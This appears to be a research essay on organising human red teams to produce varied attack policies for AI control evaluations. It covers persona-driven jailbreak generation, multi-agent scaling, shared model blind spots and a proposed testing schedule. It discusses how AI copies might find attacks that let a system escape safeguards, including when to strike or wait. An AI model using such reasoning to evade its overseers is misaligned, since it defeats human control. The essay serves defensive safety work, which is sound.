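Instructions can increase the variety of models' answers, some more than others. Wenger and Kenett told models to be as "novel, original, and bold as possible" and promised them $200 for the highest score. The average distance between models rose from 0.46 to 0.58, closing about two fifths of the gap with people. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

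Another method is to give each copy a persona, a short description of someone whose point of view it should adopt. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persona Teaming* with GPT-4o, which is now outdated. The model rewrote test prompts to provoke unsafe answers, making 2,000 attempts per condition. Some conditions used one fixed persona, while others generated personas to suit each prompt. The variety score below is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

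| Persona | Successful attempts | Variety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 |
| Political strategist (fixed expert) | 18% | 0.49 |
| Historical revisionist (fixed expert) | 28% | 0.51 |
| Stay-at-home mother (fixed ordinary user) | 13% | 0.60 |
| Yoga instructor (fixed ordinary user) | 13% | 0.54 |
| Newly generated experts | 23% | 0.62 |
| Newly generated ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 |

Fixed expert personas succeeded more often than no persona, but their prompts were less varied. Generating new expert personas kept most of the gain in success without losing variety, and generating new ordinary-user personas gave the most variety. A manager who chose by success rate alone would pick the historical revisionist persona, which produced one of the narrowest sets of prompts.

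The variety score counts words, so it can't show whether the personas led to new attack families or just to new vocabulary. GPT-4o also played the attacker, the target and the judge, which could distort the success rates. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate weaker models that make the same mistakes as they do. A persona can also only draw on what the model already knows, so a copy playing a surgeon may recall medical facts that it would otherwise have ignored, but it can't gain new ones.

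### What does coordination add?

A fair test of whether copies gain anything by working together gives a single agent as much computing power as the whole team. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as searching the web or running a program. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for 260 combinations of model, task and team design in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. In some designs, agents worked separately and a program pasted their results together. In others, they debated, reported to a leader, or did both.

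| Task | Worst team design, relative to one agent | Best team design, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in a crafting game | −70% | −39% |

In financial analysis, where agents could research different aspects of a company at once, the best team succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for a single agent. In a crafting game, where each step depended on the one before, even the best team succeeded only 35% of the time, compared with 57% for a single agent. The teams did worse because they split simple jobs into needless pieces and used their budget on messages.

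Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. The newest models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Today's models are much stronger, so a single agent can presumably exceed 45% on more kinds of tasks, although people also give stronger models harder work.

The program that pasted together the results of agents working separately didn't compare them or pick the best one, so a good answer could get lost among bad ones. The large losses for these agents are therefore not evidence against pooling. An attacker who could test each plan would do better.

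*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect little from teamwork. A message that one agent writes from its notes can't contain more information about the right answer than the notes do. An agent that reads all the notes and uses them perfectly can therefore do at least as well as one that reads only the message. Tran and Kiela also tested five team designs on questions that require several facts in sequence. With equal reasoning budgets, a single agent matched or beat all five, except when the budget was too small for any useful reasoning.

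Real models don't use long notes perfectly, so a team can do better than a single agent on long tasks. Anchan and Sen describe an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. In their made-up example, its chance of a mistake rises from about 1% on the first transaction to 19% on the hundredth, as its notes pile up. It would complete all 100 without a mistake only about once in 50,000 tries. If a fresh agent instead took over after every five transactions, with a short summary from the previous one, and each handover added about a 2% chance of failure, the team would succeed about 16% of the time.

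They also ran a real version with a small open model. They measured the model's error rate and the loss from each handover, and predicted that a chain of agents would start to win at about ten steps. It did win at 20, 50 and 100 steps, the only lengths they tried. They cite an experiment by Meyerson and colleagues in which agents completed a million-step puzzle without an error by taking one step each and voting on it.

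Coordinated copies could carry out a far longer plan than a single long-running copy. This benefit comes from starting afresh with short notes, so it doesn't require the copies to have different ideas, and one agent that regularly cleared its own notes would get it too.

Coordinating more copies also takes more work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents built applications together, each agent processed the least text when there were about eight of them. That is a measure of work, though, and gives little evidence of when a larger set would stop finding new things.

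Equal budgets are the right way to isolate the effect of teamwork, but an AI system with access to a lot of computing power wouldn't have to keep to them. Its advantage over people may come mostly from how many possibilities it can check. Suppose a red team has pooled 200 weaknesses and wants to know which pairs might work together. There are 19,900 pairs, so checking them all at ten minutes each would take one person more than 3,300 hours. A human team would check only the pairs that looked promising, but a thousand AI copies could check every pair.

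### A model with a blind spot

A simple model shows how much shared blind spots could matter. By the pooling formula, if 20 people search independently and each has a 10% chance of finding any given attack, together they find 88% of the attacks.

Now suppose each run of an AI model also finds 10% of the attacks, but 30% of all attacks lie in a blind spot that every run shares. If b is the size of the blind spot, q is the chance that one run finds a given attack outside it, and n is the number of runs, together they find

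(1 - b) × (1 - (1 - q)^n)

Here b is 0.3 and q is 0.1 / 0.7, or about 14%. As n grows, the second bracket approaches 1 and the total approaches 70%, which no number of runs can exceed. The table also includes people who share a 25% blind spot, because testers with similar careers are not really independent.

| Number searching | Independent people | People with a 25% blind spot | AI runs with a 30% blind spot |
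|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 38% | 38% |
| 20 | 88% | 71% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 75% | 70% |

The large advantage of 20 people over 20 runs nearly disappears when the people also share a blind spot, so a group isn't necessarily varied just because its members are human.

The 30% is an invented figure. Chen's shared failure rates of 5% to 13% are for 67 models together, on questions with known answers, so they can't be used to estimate the size of one model's blind spot for attacks. Real blind spots also have no sharp boundary, because a model may find some attacks only rarely. An attack that appears once in 10,000 runs has a 1% chance of appearing in 100 runs but a 95% chance in 30,000, so a blind spot shrinks as runs become cheaper and attackers can do more of them.

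The copies would be dangerous even with the blind spot, because one unblocked attack is enough for an escape. Suppose there are 100 attack families, and the developer blocks the 88 that the 20 independent people find. The copies can find only 70 of the 100, but on average about eight of those will be ones the people missed.

The developer is worse off if the model can also find attacks that no person would think of. Adding 40 families of these brings the total to 140. The people's 88 are only 63% of that total, while a thousand runs find 110, or 79%. After the developer blocks everything on the people's list, the copies still have about 48 attack families, the earlier eight plus the new 40.

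Hiring more testers would find only some of these attacks. With 40 testers instead of 20, about one of the eight would still be missed, and so would all 40 of the attacks that people never think of.

### A lower bound or a poor proxy?

Human results can be read as a lower bound on what a capable AI system would find, since the system has read more than any of the testers, can run in thousands of copies and doesn't get tired. Tests of idea generation give this view some support. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026) reports that models beat the average person on these tests in most independent comparisons.

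The best people still outperform the models, however, and a red team doesn't recruit average people. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* found that larger models produced more original associations, but each increase in size helped less than the last. Neither source tested attack planning, where a model's knowledge of software may matter more than its ability to think of new uses for everyday objects.

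In the example with 140 attack families, the copies find 110 and the people find 88, so the lower bound holds for the number found. It does not hold for which ones are found, because about 26 of the people's 88 are in the model's blind spot.

The other reading is that human teams are a poor proxy and their results can be wrong in either direction. A developer might spend months defending against the 26 plans that the system would never produce, and no time on the 48 that it would. The second error is more serious because it can let the system escape, while the first wastes effort.

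The evidence fits this second reading better. Models resemble each other more than people do, which suggests they search a different and perhaps narrower range of ideas. In hacking contests, AI agents also found some puzzles easy that people found hard, and vice versa.

It is still sensible to assume that AI copies could find any plan a human tester has found. Even if the current model misses a plan, the next one may not, and it may have read about the plan during training. But a plan's absence from the human list is only weak evidence that AI copies would miss it too.

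A developer could measure how much human and AI attacks differ by having 20 human testers and several thousand runs of a model attack the same practice system, then counting the kinds of attack that only one group found. Even if both groups found nearly all the same kinds, they could also have missed the same ones, since models learn largely from what people have written.

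## How should a red team be organised to produce a wide range of attack policies?

In a control evaluation, the red team has to supply an attack policy, which is the attacker's plan for what to do and when to act or hold back. A developer who tests safeguards against only one or two policies learns little about how they would handle others. People tend to find more kinds of attack when they work apart, but they are better at combining and checking plans when they talk, so red team members probably need to work both separately and together. Several experiments have compared ways of mixing the two.

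### Working alone first, then meeting

*Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) compared two ways for groups of four to invent products for students in 30 minutes. In the team format, they worked together throughout. In the hybrid format, they worked alone for ten minutes, then spent 20 minutes sharing their ideas and adding new ones. Afterwards, each group chose its five best ideas. The 44 participants came from a product design course and tried both formats. A panel of 41 business students rated the ideas from one to ten.

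| | Hybrid | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 28.5 | 11.8 |
| Average rating of all ideas | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Average rating of the five best ideas | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Average rating of the five ideas the group chose | 4.6 | 4.8 |

Hybrid groups had more and better ideas, but they were bad at recognising the best ones. The five ideas they chose were rated no higher than their average idea, so choosing at random would have worked about as well. Eighty-eight potential customers rated the hybrid groups' choices slightly higher than the teams', but again no higher than the hybrid groups' average idea. People who ranked their own ideas alone agreed with the judges more than groups did.

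Teams built on the previous idea more often, which supporters of brainstorming consider one of its main benefits. But ideas produced this way were no better than the others, and by one measure they were slightly worse.

There is reason for some caution about the finding on the best ideas. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From* describes an earlier draft that found the opposite, with teams producing better top ideas than hybrid groups given equal time. The published experiment had only 11 groups, and the analysis treated each judge's rating as a separate observation, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The difference in the number of ideas is easier to trust because it matches older brainstorming experiments. But no participants worked alone for the full 30 minutes, so we can't tell whether the meeting was more useful than another 20 minutes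 of solo work.

There is also some evidence against starting alone. In *Asynchronous Brainstorming in an Industrial Setting* (2015), employees of a technology company exchanged written ideas, and those who worked as a group first and then alone did better than those who did the reverse. In a second experiment, employees who worked alone but periodically reviewed the group's ideas did better than those who worked as a group throughout. Utley's *Alternate Solo & Team* quotes a summary of three other experiments in which alternating between solo and group work produced the most ideas.

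These results concern the number of ideas, though, and meeting first may lead all the members to think about the same few categories. If a red team wants variety, its members should therefore probably start by working alone. They can still benefit from solo work after a meeting by adding a second solo round.

### How often should testers see each other's work?

In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) put people in groups of three and asked each person to find the shortest route through all 25 cities on a map. Everyone had 17 attempts. Some people saw the other two members' latest routes after every attempt, some after every third attempt, and some never.

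| Contact | Trials in which someone found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33% | 21 |
| Every third round | 48% | 28 |
| None | 44% | 31 |

Constant contact led people to settle too early on a fairly good route. The gap between occasional contact and none could easily be due to chance, but occasional contact also gave better routes on average. Even the person with the best route so far improved it after seeing the others' worse routes, apparently because those included good stretches missing from their own.

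In another version, people could reload their own best route with one click. They tried 20% to 29% fewer routes, and the success rate with occasional contact fell from 48% to 39%. A tester who keeps editing an attack that once worked may get stuck in the same way, so it could help to start some sessions from scratch.

The participants exchanged only routes, and the software immediately told them how long each one was. Bernstein and colleagues don't expect their result to hold where the number of different contributions matters more than their quality. A red team trying to list as many attack families as possible is such a case, and the groups without contact did try the most routes. Occasional contact makes more sense once testers have a list and want to improve its plans.

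### Sharing facts without sharing plans

Testers need to know how the target works, and having twelve people discover the same facts separately would be wasteful. In *Network Structure and Performance in Information and Solution Spaces*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) tested how the connections between people affect their search for facts and answers. Groups of 16 had 25 minutes to work out the attackers, target, location and time of an imaginary terrorist attack. Participants could search for clues, pass them to their contacts and see their contacts' current answers. In some groups, most of a person's contacts were also in contact with each other, which is called clustering.

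Boston University's *Collaboration Has Its Limits* reports that clustered groups were 5% more efficient at finding different clues, but less clustered groups came up with 17.5% more theories. People in a cluster could see what others had already found and look for something else, but they could also see one another's answers and tended to copy them, including wrong ones.

People in a network of four tight-knit foursomes earned more money than people in the two less clustered networks. But participants were paid for each minute they had a correct answer entered, even if they had copied it. A red team gains nothing from a second copy of the same plan, so copying is worse for a red team than it was for players of this game.

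In an earlier version of the paper, *Facts and Figuring* (2014), Shore and colleagues suggest that people gathering information should share raw facts but keep their working theories to themselves. They didn't test this arrangement, but a red team could easily adopt it. Testers would share what they learn about the target, such as which tools the model can use, but keep their plans private. Since a question can give away the plan behind it, the organiser could post answers for everyone without saying who asked.

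### Does it help to appoint a dissenter?

Some organisations ask one member of a group to play devil's advocate, arguing against whatever the others prefer. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared this with sincere disagreement. Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer (described by Nemeth in *How to Make the Best Decisions*, Spirituality & Health, 2018). One member was secretly working for the experimenters and typed the same objections in every condition. In some groups the objections appeared sincere, while in others everyone knew the experimenters had asked for them.

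Afterwards, participants listed as many solutions as they could. Only sincere dissent increased the number of solutions. A devil's advocate had no significant effect, even when the others knew the advocate believed the objections. In an earlier experiment about compensation for an injury, people who faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the view they already held.

Nemeth's explanation is that people respond differently to someone playing a part, partly because trying to change that person's mind is pointless. Nemeth has similar doubts about red teaming because it also involves role-play. The role-play matters less when testers can run a plan, because a successful attack is convincing even if its author was playing a part.

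Other experiments give slightly more support to formal techniques. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate made better assumptions than groups in which someone argued for a rival plan, but took longer to produce plans. The experiment compared two kinds of appointed dissent, so it can't show whether either is better than none. Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues, in *Group-level integrative complexity*, found that disagreement helped groups distinguish between different views, and that stopping to recap the discussion helped them bring those views together.

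A red-team organiser may not need to appoint someone to play the dissenter. If testers have already written private plans, the organiser can use those plans to find people who really disagree and put them in the same group. For example, one tester may expect an AI system to act at the first opportunity, while another expects it to wait for months.

### A week for twelve testers

The following schedule takes 24 hours of each tester's time. No one has tested it as a whole, and the hours are guesses, but there is some evidence for each step.

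| Day | Work | Hours per tester |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Everyone writes at least ten plans alone | 6 |
| Tuesday | Two organisers pool the plans and merge duplicates | 0 |
| Wednesday and Thursday | Four cells of three combine and develop plans | 12 |
| Friday | Everyone works alone on the gaps | 6 |

On Monday, testers write their plans before any discussion. This keeps them from losing ideas while they wait to speak and from settling into the same few categories. They should also write down single weaknesses and half-finished plans, which the cells may be able to use. Ulrich, who worked on the hybrid experiment, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Group Dynamics May Be Killing Innovation* that a specific quota and deadline ensure that everyone contributes. The organisers shouldn't give all twelve testers the same list of known attacks or the same AI-generated suggestions. They can add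 AI models' plans to the pool on Tuesday instead.

On Tuesday, two organisers separately sort the 120 plans, ten from each of twelve testers, into attack families. They then settle their differences, because small disagreements about what counts as a family can greatly change an estimate of how many families are missing. They merge only true duplicates and keep every plan that just one person proposed. They also remove the names so that nobody favours a plan because a senior colleague wrote it.

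**On Wednesday and Thursday**, the cells combine weaknesses and develop the results into full plans. The experiments on puzzles and on combining ideas support using groups for this step, and so does *Beyond Idea Generation* (2016). When participants received one game idea to develop, groups' versions got higher overall ratings than those of individuals or nominal groups. Cells of three seem large enough, since groups of four and five did no better than groups of three at the letters-to-numbers puzzle.

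The organisers should give each of the four cells the full list of weaknesses and make it responsible for a quarter of the possible pairs. Suppose the pool contains 40 weaknesses, which make 780 pairs. Each cell would have 195 pairs to consider, which at two minutes each would take six and a half hours and leave five and a half hours to develop the promising ones. If each cell received only ten of the weaknesses, it could make 45 pairs, and the four cells would consider only 180 pairs between them.

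Members of a cell could alternate between an hour apart and an hour together, roughly matching the occasional contact that worked well in the route-finding experiment. A cell can choose which plans to develop, but it can't delete any from the pool, because groups are poor at judging their own ideas.

**Friday.** The organisers arrange all the plans in a grid, for example with the part of the system targeted along one side and the timing of the attack along the other. Empty squares may show where nobody has looked, though some will be empty because no plan could work there. Two testers work separately on each square that seems worth trying. Paulus, Baruah and Kenworthy (2018), in *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations*, recommend dividing a problem into parts because people then search each part more deeply.

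The grid includes only categories that somebody has already thought of, so testers should spend the last two hours looking for plans that don't fit any of them.

### What should the organisers record?

If a cell submits a plan on Thursday from a family that nobody had listed on Monday, the plan may have come from the group's discussion, or one member may have thought of it alone. To tell which, the organisers need to know who first proposed the plan and what that person had already seen, including colleagues' plans, published attacks and suggestions from AI tools.

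The red team also needs to record the hours worked. If a cell of three finds 12 new families of attack policies in 36 person-hours, and three people working alone find nine in 18 person-hours, the cell has found more in total but fewer per person-hour.

Every plan should have an attack family and a short explanation of why it belongs there, so that someone else can re-sort the plans using a different definition. This also applies to plans that failed and plans that a cell chose not to develop.

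When testers can run a plan, they should run it several times, because one success doesn't show how often it works. CSET reports that entrants in a red-teaming event at DEF CON 2024 had to show that an input was statistically likely to produce bad output, because a language model can respond differently to the same input.

### Cost, experts and weak plans

The schedule uses 288 hours of testers' time, the same as 24 hours of meetings with all twelve. The extra work is mostly sorting the plans. If two organisers spend five minutes each on every plan, 120 plans take them 20 hours in total. A team with less time can shorten the work in cells and keep the private lists, which take the least time.

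Testing the plans could take far longer than inventing them. If the pool contains 45 families and each needs a day of engineering, testing one plan from each takes nine working weeks. If the developer doesn't have that much time, several people who didn't write the plans could rate them to help choose which to test. They should rate them separately, since group discussion seems to make judgement worse. It would still be wise to test a few low-rated plans, chosen at random, in case the raters missed something.

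A few experts can find fewer attack families than a larger group of ordinary testers, even if each expert is four times as good. Suppose two experts can each find 40% of the attack families, and twelve ordinary testers can each find 10%. Working independently, the experts would find 64% between them and the ordinary testers would find 72%. Girotra and colleagues found large differences between individuals and suggest that it might be best to find the top performers and use only them if those differences last, but it's unclear whether they do.

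If some attacks require knowledge that only experts have, adding ordinary testers doesn't help find them. A sensible team of twelve would include a few experts alongside people with different backgrounds. The experts should write their plans alone on Monday so that the others don't follow them.

The objection I find hardest to dismiss is that a red team could collect many varied but weak plans and neglect a strong one.

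Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *'Open' Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, found something similar in a two-week programming contest. They randomly assigned entrants to different sharing rules, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. When entrants could see each other's work during the contest, they tried fewer approaches, and their scores rose smoothly and clustered near the top. When they couldn't see it until the end, they tried more approaches but put considerable effort into poor ones.

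Boudreau and Lakhani conclude that early sharing is probably more useful when people already know an effective solution, and late sharing when they don't. So if one of Monday's plans clearly works, a cell should spend both days strengthening it while the other three continue the wider search. The final results should also list the strongest plan separately.

### A trial that would answer the question

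None of these experiments involved attacking an AI system. A direct test could randomly assign 240 people to 30 interacting teams of four or 30 nominal groups of four. Everyone would attack the same practice system with the same AI tools for the same number of hours, and every team and nominal group would have the same limit on attempts. The test would have no public leaderboard, because members of the nominal groups could use it to learn about each other's progress.

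The main outcome would be the number of attack families per group. Judges would sort the plans into families without knowing which came from teams. With 30 groups of each kind, the trial would reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more (at 80% power and 5% significance). If the number of families had a standard deviation of five, that would be about three and a half families.

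This is enough to detect a loss as large as the one in spoken brainstorming, but it could easily miss a modest advantage for teams that type. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people, or 960. If scores from a short solo test beforehand explained half of the variation between groups, the trial could detect a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations without any extra people. Even without that test, the trial would be larger than many laboratory experiments. Brodbeck and colleagues, for example, had 12 groups per condition, enough to detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations.

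To compare the best results, the organisers would rerun each group's most successful plans and use only the new scores, because a plan could have scored well the first time by chance.

The trial would also show which plans came only from teams or only from nominal groups, which is the most direct answer to whether groups devise different plans. But chance alone would produce many such plans. If every group of either kind had a 5% chance of finding a certain family of plans, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that it turned up only among the teams or only among the nominal groups. For a single family chosen in advance, if no nominal groups found it, at least six teams would have to find it for the difference to be statistically significant. With dozens of families to compare, the standard should be stricter.

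Recruiting enough people looks feasible. Boudreau and Lakhani's contest offered only $18,000 in prizes, and an earlier version of their paper, *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results* (2013), reports 733 participants. Paying 240 testers $50 an hour for eight hours would cost $96,000. Eight hours may be too short for elaborate plans, but 24 hours would triple the cost. Another 120 people would make 30 groups whose members work alone first and then meet, so that this mixed format could be compared with the other two.
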